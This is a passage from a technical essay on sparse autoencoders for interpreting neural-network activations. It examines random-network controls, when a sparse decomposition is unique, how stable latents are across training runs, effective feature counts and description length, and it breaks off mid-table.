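Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same few strengths. Small-scale tests by Heap and colleagues suggested that much of this sparse structure also survives a nonlinear layer.

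To test the second, they created artificial inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five active on average, and passed them through a random two-layer network with ReLU units. The control was Gaussian input with the same mean and standard deviation. They then trained SAEs with different L1 penalties on the inputs and outputs and plotted explained variance against sparsity.

As expected, the SAEs needed much less activity for the sparse inputs than for the Gaussian inputs at the same explained variance. Most of this difference disappeared after the random network, because its outputs could be reconstructed sparsely for both kinds of input. The same happened with GloVe vectors, an older set of numerical representations of words. The gap between these vectors and their Gaussian control started smaller than the gap for the artificial data, and a random network made both the vectors and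 the control look sparser.

Some of this effect could come from a change in covariance rather than from features the random network created. Multiplying Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction by a random square matrix reduces the participation ratio from $d$ to about $d/2$, because the matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. The result is still Gaussian and has no sparse features, but an SAE can now explain more of its variance with fewer latents. The network in the experiment was wider and nonlinear, so the size of its effect would differ, but the outputs should still be compared with Gaussian data that have the *outputs'* covariance. A control that matches only the inputs doesn't remove this effect. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or amplification matters more in language models.

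### Whose sparsity is it?

An SAE result on real activations can therefore beat the Gaussian control by a wide margin and still reflect the structure of the text rather than the network's computation. Only one word can occupy each position in a text, and most topics are rare, so activations that follow the text closely will be sparse whatever the network does with them. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is why SAE results for random networks look so good on language. They contrast this with earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way an unusual word is.

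*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, generalises the argument. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe their statistics, from features of the model, which its computations use. Its simplest example is a network that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although the pairs in the data happen to lie on a complicated curve. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might conclude that the network represents it, even though no later computation depends on it.

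A random network with the same embeddings helps with this kind of structure, because whatever appears in both networks can't be the result of training the layers between. But the comparison can't rule out structure that is a by-product of training. In another of the post's examples, a layer of ten neurons learns to approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction, the weighted sum of neurons that gives the answer. The other nine dimensions exist because the layer builds the curve from ten bent lines. Nothing in an SAE's training favours the direction that matters, and an SAE trained on the ten activations may return several tidy latents. In a real layer, thousands of such computations could overlap, which would make the unused directions much harder to recognise.

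The post's examples don't show how much of the sparsity in actual language models is of this kind. Sparsity inherited from the text is just as useful as any other for compressing activations or monitoring them for a topic, but the activations of one layer are not enough to show that the network *uses* few features at a time. In the $x^2$ example, the missing information is easy to get from the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations, which points along the one relevant direction on every input. For larger networks, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommends methods that draw on several layers, on gradients or on the weights, but it expresses doubt that any public method yet handles all of its examples.

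## Retraining to see whether the same features return

Explained variance measures how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations, but not whether other dictionaries would do equally well. Retraining the SAE from different random weights helps test this. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, every run should find the same directions, whereas runs on a round Gaussian cloud should find different ones. Rotating such a cloud doesn't change its distribution, so rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder together doesn't change its average error. Every rotated copy of the best dictionary is therefore equally good, and the starting weights determine which one training finds.

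However, runs can also disagree on sparse data if training fails to find directions that exist. They can agree on data that aren't sparse if they share starting conditions, or if the data are Gaussian but vary more along some axes than others, so that every run has the same few directions to find. Before interpreting either result, we need to know when a sparse decomposition is unique.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

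Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and let $k$ be the number of latents active on each input. Uniqueness depends on three conditions:

- *The directions overlap little.* The restricted isometry property requires $(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$ for some $\delta$ below 1 and every list $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. In words, a short sum of directions must be about as long as its list of strengths.
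- *Few are active at once.* The condition is $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$, where the spark is the size of the smallest set of columns that are linearly dependent. If two different codes of $k$ latents gave the same activation vector, their difference would be a sum of at most $2k$ directions equal to zero. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so $k$ can't exceed $d/2$.
- *The inputs are varied enough.* If $S$ and $S'$ are the sets of latents active on two independent inputs, then $P(S\cap S'=\{i\})>0$ must hold for every latent $i$. Two features that always occur together fail this condition, because the activations contain only their combination.

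*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check it directly for a large dictionary. It also describes a 2025 proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error satisfies the spark condition, but SAEs trained on language models have errors far above zero.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) replace the restricted isometry property with a measurable version that considers only combinations of latents that the data activate. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version, their errors are small and the inputs are varied enough, then their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The remaining difference vanishes as the error goes to zero.

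A short calculation shows how small the error has to be. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$ use the same dictionary, and each reconstructs an activation with an error of length at most $\varepsilon$. Then $D(z-z')$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, and the restricted isometry property gives

$$\|z-z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.166 for activations of length 1, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.41. Even with $\delta=0$, the codes could differ by 0.81, four fifths of the activation's length, so this guarantee is very weak at the errors SAEs achieve in practice.

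Two theorems from 2025 start from the true features instead. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows more features than dimensions and doesn't require the number of features $n$ to be known. The data must include at least as many inputs as features, and features must rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$.

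They also prove that a simplified training algorithm finds every feature, but the proof requires a very large dictionary. For 384 features, with three active per input and each latent active on 1% of inputs, their formula gives about 384 million latents, while an experiment with the same settings used 1,024. The proof treats latents as if they learned independently. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, training does little to push the others toward it.

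In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove full and unique recovery of the features only in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature. In one example where recovery fails, two features with opposite directions are active at once and partly cancel, as in the toy case of two features in one dimension. No method could recover both strengths from what remains, so the failure comes from the activations and isn't particular to SAEs.

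Language-model activations are known to meet only some of these conditions. Billions of training tokens are more than enough for a hundred thousand features, and $k$ is usually far below $d/2$, though the experimenter chooses it. Overlap among learned latents is moderate. Nelson and colleagues measure it by summing a latent's squared cosines with the others in a set $S$, then averaging over the set. For random directions, this average is about $(|S|-1)/d$, which is 0.10 for 80 latents in 768 dimensions. They measured 0.18 for TopK on Pythia-160M, and 0.11 after adding a penalty on overlap. The overlap among the true features, as opposed to the learned latents, is unknown.

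The condition on co-occurrence almost certainly fails. With 131,072 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.3%, whereas a feature for Detroit would nearly always occur together with one for American cities. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a decomposition could be unique without meeting them. But without a guarantee of uniqueness, disagreement between runs can't rule out a sparse code.

### Runs that disagree on sparse data

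Nelson and colleagues generated activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, each with a positive or negative strength when active, and trained several SAEs on them from different seeds. They then trained SAEs on Pythia-160M activations in the same way, using 4,096 latents with 40 active. The agreement column shows the average cosine between matched latents from two runs.

| Autoencoder | Error, artificial data | Agreement, artificial data | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
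|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| Penalty on overlap added | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

The artificial data were perfectly sparse, yet the TopK runs disagreed badly, partly because ordinary TopK latents can't be negative. An SAE would have needed two latents per direction, or 8,192 in all. Allowing negative values fixed most of the dictionary, but the one-step encoder still often chose the wrong latents. When a slower algorithm picked latents from the same dictionaries one at a time, the runs agreed much better on which were active. Replacing the encoder with one that refines its choice over five steps made the runs agree almost perfectly, so the disagreement had come from the SAE's design. Design mattered in a similar way for the crowded 3,200-feature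 code, where three of four designs recovered almost nothing.

The five-step encoder again gave the lowest error on Pythia, but its runs agreed with each other less than those of any other version. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may have many sparse descriptions that are almost equally good, and a more flexible encoder may be able to reach more of them. Training the same encoder on Gaussian data with Pythia's covariance would help distinguish these explanations.

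### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no natural order, so comparing runs requires a matching procedure. The usual one has three steps:

1. Scale every decoder direction to length 1 and compute the cosine between each latent in one dictionary and each latent in the other.
2. Pair the latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. A cheaper rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share the same neighbour.
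3. Count a latent as recurring if its partner has a cosine of at least 0.7.

The choice of pairing rule matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the two rules produced sets of matched latents with 97.8% overlap.

To know whether 0.7 is high, we need the best match expected by chance. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. With $M$ candidates, the largest cosine is therefore about

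$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{z_M}{\sqrt d}$$

where $z_M$, which is slightly less than $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/M$. With 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this gives about 0.14. With 131,072 latents in Llama 3 8B's 4,096 dimensions, it gives about 0.07. A cosine of 0.7 essentially never occurs by chance in either case.

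The formula assumes that latents can point in any direction. If all 16,384 of them lay in a shared 20-dimensional subspace, a random direction in that subspace would usually have a match above 0.7. Randomly rotating one dictionary before matching is a good check on the formula, but it can't reveal this problem because it also rotates that dictionary out of any subspace the two share. Retraining on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations can reveal it.

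The cosine threshold of 0.7 is also more lenient than it sounds. It allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other at that angle keeps only about half of its squared length.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this procedure. They counted a latent as shared only if matching the encoders and matching the decoders gave it the same partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Two runs shared 42% of their latents for TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

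The two runs shared about 39,000 latents (30% of 131,072) and chance would produce none, yet these results are often cited as a failure of SAEs. A round Gaussian cloud could not explain that overlap, although the uneven spectrum of real activations might explain some of it. The other 70% are harder to interpret. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each run could find a different selection of real features. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in the other run was unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

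However, some latents must be very likely to return and others very unlikely, so the runs didn't sample evenly from a larger pool. In nine Pythia runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be absent from the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 TopK runs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About half of the latents returned in at least 95% of the other runs, a tenth in at most 5%, and relatively few near the middle. Training longer reduced the unstable group at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The SAE design also made a large difference:

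| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU with an L1 penalty was more stable than TopK. Chen and colleagues found the same on Qwen2.5-1.5B, though they compared at most the 0.3% of latents that responded most strongly. The activations are the same for both designs, so the extra stability must come from the penalty, which also stabilised the latents around a dominant direction.

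Within TopK, a larger $k$ makes latents less likely to return. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports three training runs at each setting on Pythia-70m, which has $d=512$ dimensions. At $k=64$, 64% of latents recurred in every run, compared with 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. More than two thirds of the latents at $k=256$ were dead, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred. A $k$ of 256 is also exactly $d/2$, the limit of the spark condition, which leaves no margin for error.

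Choosing a small $k$ for this reason would be a mistake, because an L0 that is too low makes latents mix correlated features. The same correlations affect every run, so different runs could learn the same wrong directions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They report in *Position* that TopK SAEs on language-model activations can reach a consistency of 0.80. This figure is the average cosine between matched latents, not the share of latents above a threshold. If half the latents matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would count as shared. Two runs can also learn similar directions but use them on different inputs. In Nelson and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.81, but two runs typically agreed on only about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input.

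#### Agreement with other causes

Training runs can produce the same features because their starting conditions weren't independent. Paulo and Belrose report that Google's interpretability team told them every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to the good results of an earlier study, which used that collection to match latents between adjacent layers.

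Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same tokens in the same order and changed only the initial weights. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes latents easier to match across runs. A stricter test would also change the order, and ideally train each run on a separate sample of text.

Runs could also agree because some tokens are very common. A latent for a frequent word gets so many training examples that nearly every run should learn it, whether or not the network does anything interesting with the word. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. But frequency is only part of the explanation. In Pythia-70m, a randomly chosen stable latent was active more often than a randomly chosen unstable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

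A random network is a useful control here, as it was for explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the stable share of latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. Retraining therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the descriptions could not do. But the random network may well have a sparse code too, with one vector per token. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is too small to give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own latent, so different runs may have grouped the tokens differently. If so, this is another case where the data are sparse but the latents are unstable.

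### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

When a latent doesn't return in another run, that run may still represent the same part of activation space using different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces spanned by the unstable latents of different runs. The main directions of one run's subspace described another run's unstable latents almost as well as its own. They conclude that many runs use different axes for the same region.

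But the region is large. The unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, which is 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Equally large sets of stable latents had an effective rank of about 620. Two subspaces of 450 to 500 dimensions must overlap considerably in a 768-dimensional space. Separate runs on Gaussian data with an uneven spectrum would also share a subspace, because any SAE has to place its latents where the activations vary. A shared subspace is therefore much weaker evidence than a shared direction.

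To show that the mechanism is possible, Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eight features were active on each input, and 20 of the 100 lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane returned in nearly every run. Those in the plane returned only about 25% of the time, though the plane itself was partly reproducible.

This is more complicated than a free choice of axes within a plane. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time, but four evenly spaced latents would give every direction a match. If the latents had spread out around the plane, nearly all of them would have matched, so most of them probably had large components outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the toy model does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

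### Crowded neighbourhoods

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours tend to be more stable across runs. They had expected such latents to be especially unstable, as they should be if runs choose axes freely within a shared region. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In Pythia-70m at $k=64$, a stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one 82% of the time, and crowding predicted stability better than any of the five other statistics they tried.

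A latent in a crowded region can easily match a different latent in another run, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. The activity of a stable latent and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation between matched latents was higher, at 0.95. This shows that the stable latents were matching their true counterparts rather than arbitrary members of a shared subspace.

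This also helps explain how crowding can be compatible with uniqueness. The original restricted isometry property rules out any large overlap between directions, but the version that Nelson and colleagues use applies only to latents that activate together. In Pythia-70m, the activity of a stable latent was almost uncorrelated with that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, so close directions may do little harm if they usually activate on different inputs.

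The check covers only stable latents, so it doesn't contradict the claim about unstable ones. The pattern may also vary between models. In GPT-2, crowding was still the best single predictor, but it scored only 70%.

### Sparse and dense readings of the unstable part

When retraining recovers the same subspace but different directions within it, retraining alone can't distinguish the sparse and dense explanations of a flat geometry. Under the sparse explanation, the subspace contains definite features that training can't separate, perhaps because they are too rare, too close together or nearly always active with others. This was the case in the toy model, where the 20 features in the plane were real. Under the dense explanation, the activations have no preferred directions within the subspace, and each run divides it up arbitrarily.

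Gerasimov and colleagues describe a diagnostic that might show whether the subspace spanned by the unstable latents contains definite features. They take inputs on which exactly one unstable latent is active, then subtract the contributions of all the stable latents. The resulting vectors should cluster around a limited number of directions if the subspace contains definite features that are sometimes active alone, but not if the vectors form a round cloud. In the toy model, the cluster centres were considerably closer to the true features than the unstable latents they replaced. However, the number of features there was known, and they present the method only as a diagnostic. In a real model, one would have to compare the clusters with those found in Gaussian data with the same covariance.

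This ambiguity matters more if the unstable latents carry much of the activation. Based on how often each latent activates in GPT-2, a typical token activates about 38 stable latents, 3 unstable ones and 23 in between. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting randomly chosen unstable latents barely changed explained variance or prediction loss, even when they deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But a random choice could miss a few latents with a very large effect, such as those that cancel one another around the dominant direction.

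They also built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Most of what an SAE captures in this layer can therefore be written as short sums of recurring directions, which favours the sparse explanation for that part. About 11% of the variance remains unexplained at $k=64$, and retraining can't show whether it is sparse or dense, because no latent represents it.

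## Counting the features and the length of the description

The sparse explanation needs a large set of features, usually more than the layer has dimensions. Counting live latents, those that activate at least once on a sample of text, does not confirm that the network has this many. The experimenter chooses the width of the dictionary, and a wider one usually has more live latents even though the network is the same.

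Part of the increase comes from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a wider dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use the example of coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Replacing six latents for three colours and three shapes with nine for their combinations raises the number of latents by half and halves L0. Both changes make the code look sparser, although the activations are the same.

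Absorption distorts the count differently. When the latent for American cities stops activating on "Detroit", the number of latents stays the same, but the latents no longer correspond one to one with features.

A count of live latents also gives the same weight to a latent that activates on one token in ten million as to one that activates on every tenth token. The rarer latent may not activate at all in a small sample, in which case it isn't counted.

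### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives rare latents less weight. They add up each latent's activation over all inputs $s$ and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share $p_i$. The effective number of features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons $N$ gives a measure of superposition, $\psi$:

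$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If 1,000 latents are live, but ten of them split 90% of the activation equally and the other 990 split the rest equally, $F$ is about 22. The participation ratio of the same shares is about 12. All three counts (1,000, 22 and 12) are Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species with more or less weight on the rare ones.

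It is safer to treat $F$ as a summary of how evenly the latents share the total activation than as a literal count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, but if the 1,000 latents stood for independent features, keeping them all at right angles would take 1,000 dimensions, even if most of the features were rarely active.

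To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost complete. They trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations. The resulting estimates of superposition correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. A high correlation means that the measure ranks networks well, but it would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true value.

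The scale does depend on the SAE. In another test, a network with 64 hidden neurons had to determine whether one of three groups of four bits, picked by a control signal, contained an odd number of ones. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the latents entirely during training. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing at every size they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. A plateau is therefore some evidence that the count reflects the network, but only within a range of penalties that nobody knows in advance for a language model. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not reading $F$ as a literal count.

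One such comparison used dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. Dropout reduced $F$ by up to half, although earlier work had found that it makes individual neurons respond to more features. $F$ likely fell because the network stores each feature redundantly across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

The results on algorithmic tasks are more relevant to sparsity. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. As the reversal network shrank from 45 dimensions, $\psi$ rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression reduced $F$ and eventually made performance collapse, but $\psi$ never rose above 1. This is expected if nearly every input needs the same features, because superposition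 works only when few features are active at once. The evidence depends on the compression, however, because $\psi$ below 1 in an ordinary network could equally mean that the network has a sparse code and dimensions to spare.

For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents. About 21,000 of these were live in the MLP layer where $F$ peaked. The paper's text gives the effective number of features as 5,600, but its figure shows a peak of 10,000. With 512 neurons, that is about 11 or 20 effective features per neuron. Because of this discrepancy, the result is usable only as a rough order of magnitude.

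#### Breadth of use and sparsity

Suppose 100 latents carry equal shares of the total activation. Every $p_i$ is then 1/100 and $F$ is 100, whether one latent activates on each input or all 100 do. In a layer of 50 neurons, $\psi$ is 2 in both cases. $F$ therefore measures how broadly the network's inputs, taken together, use the dictionary. Like the covariance matrix, it cannot distinguish the two cases, because it averages over inputs before counting latents.

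The control data, a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, have no features but can still produce a large $\psi$. If an SAE with 3,200 latents spreads its directions evenly around the cloud, each direction carries about the same share of the activation, so $F$ is close to 3,200 and $\psi$ is close to 32. Real activations might even score lower than the control, because some of their latents activate much more often than others. A large $\psi$ is therefore poor evidence of superposition unless other tests have already established that the code is sparse.

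Applying the same formula to one input at a time would help because it would give an effective number of active latents for that input, which is 1 in the first case above and 100 in the second (if their values are equal). Weakly active latents would count for less than they do in L0, but the result would still depend on the $k$ or penalty that the experimenter chose.

### Description length

A fairer comparison is based on the number of bits needed to describe an activation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. This measure takes the dictionary's width into account, because picking one latent out of many takes more bits than picking one out of a few.

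There are $\binom{3200}{20}$ ways to choose 20 active latents out of 3,200, so specifying which ones are active takes $\log_2\binom{3200}{20} \approx 172$ bits. Adding 8 bits for each of the 20 values brings the total to 332 bits. Sending the 100 coordinates of the activation vector at 8 bits each would take 800 bits, so the SAE description appears to be less than half as long.

But the saving counts only if both descriptions have the same error. With 8 bits per coordinate, the error can be as low as about 0.01% of the variance, while an SAE might leave 10% unexplained. Rewriting the earlier limit on clustering in bits shows that the best possible code for a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions needs

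$$R = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{U}$$

bits per input to leave a fraction $U$ of the variance unexplained. For 100 dimensions and an error of 10%, this is only 166 bits. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance with 332 bits is therefore twice as expensive as a good dense code. Rounding its values to 3 bits would bring it down to 232, which is still more than 166. To match the dense code at 332 bits, it would have to explain 99% of the variance.

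A truly sparse code can be clearly more accurate than the dense code at the same length. In the artificial 3,200-feature code, every active feature has a strength of 1, so the description only needs to list which features are active. When exactly 20 are active, 172 bits describe the input with no error, whereas the best code for a round Gaussian cloud would leave about 9% of the variance unexplained at that length. Finding the right latents is difficult, though, and most SAE designs failed to do so on this code.

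#### The comparison for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simple upper bound on the description length, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, where $B$ is the number of bits per value and $D$ is the number of latents. They apply it to a published SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 original coordinates. By the same formula, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need about 2,006 bits. The paper reports 13,993, apparently because it multiplies $B$ and $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them.

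Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the alternatives are treated as exact. Correcting for this removes most of the saving. Describing a point from a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions takes about 1,470 bits at an error of 7%, and fewer if the cloud has an uneven spectrum. The SAE's figure of 1,405 bits is also too high, because it includes the order of the active latents, which doesn't matter. Leaving the order out reduces it to about 1,100 bits. The SAE's description may still be shorter, but by about a quarter rather than a factor of four.

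Learned compression shows that a fixed number of bits per coordinate can be a weak baseline. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), GPT-2 Small predicted text as well with one layer's activations compressed to 150 bits per token as it did with the uncompressed 12,288 bits. That method preserves predictions rather than variance, so its 150 bits can't be compared directly with the SAE's 1,100.

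The description length also includes the dictionary. A lookup table with one entry for each of a billion activations could identify any of them exactly in 30 bits, but sending the table would take another 5,376 bits per activation, so this would not compress the data. For the GPT-2 SAE, the dictionary adds only about 0.13 bits per token if its length is divided across a billion tokens.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that activate whole blocks of directions at once, using activations from the vision model DINOv3. Its description length includes the bits needed to identify the active directions or blocks and to describe whatever the autoencoder leaves unexplained. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. For example, choosing 8 of 1,000 blocks takes about 64 bits, while choosing 32 separate directions out of 4,000 takes about 265. At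 an error of 20%, which hardly affected image classification or segmentation, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. So a short description from an ordinary SAE doesn't show that single directions are the best units.

#### When a shorter description splits features

Description length can also help choose the width of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values on images of handwritten digits, keeping the reconstruction error the same. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits, and minimising L0 alone would have favoured these. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width and L0, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

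The same criterion can decide whether to split features. Let features A and B each be active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has a lower L0. To compare the lengths, add up the entropies of the individual latents:

| Both active on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
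|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The criterion keeps A and B separate when the features are independent, because splitting makes the description slightly longer, but it prefers the split when they are strongly correlated. This preference depends on encoding each latent separately. A code that used the correlations would need 0.94 bits for the independent features and 0.68 bits for the correlated ones, whichever dictionary it used. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand each latent without considering all the others. That argument is about explanation and does not establish which features the network has.

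*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) works out how avoiding the mixed latents described in *Sparse but Wrong* affects the length of the description, measured in active latents instead of bits. In its simplified model, the features are orthogonal. A clean dictionary has one feature per latent, and each additional active latent reduces the squared error by exactly one unit. When mixing gives the lowest error at a given L0, any clean dictionary with an equally low error must have more active latents. The length of the shortest accurate description is evidence of how compressible the activations are, but the latents in that description may be mixtures of features.

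### Whether splitting ends

If a dictionary could grow until every latent matched one feature, the number of latents would be a count of the features. Leask and colleagues looked for such a size using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in error. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every existing latent tended to reduce the error, because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries evidently add missing features as well as splitting old ones, and the total number of latents doesn't show how much of the growth comes from each.

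Leask and colleagues then trained a meta-SAE, which takes the decoder directions of another SAE as its data. It had 2,304 latents and expressed each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four meta-SAE directions. The sum for Albert Einstein, for instance, included directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given such a list of parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

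The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the latents' directions. If those directions were spread evenly across 768 dimensions, four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the latents clearly share components. But the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. In that case, the Einstein latent would combine a feature of its own with several more general ones, and describing it using only the general ones would lose information. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of indivisible features, though they tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

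*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, and that the inputs include every combination of $K$ features at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that any smaller dictionary that also reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least $2K$ directions for some activations. It also proves that, with the right sparsity, wider SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. However, this second guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers is proportional to the square root of the width, and that square root is only about 362 for 131,072 latents.

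Their explanation of splitting uses three related features: pet, dog and cat. An SAE with one latent for these features learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can represent each feature separately, but a dog then activates two latents instead of one. Splitting should therefore reverse at large widths, provided L0 is high enough to allow the extra active latent.

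Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with 512 to 131,072 latents. For inputs beginning with the letter "a", the table shows how often the best latent for that letter was active:

| Latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
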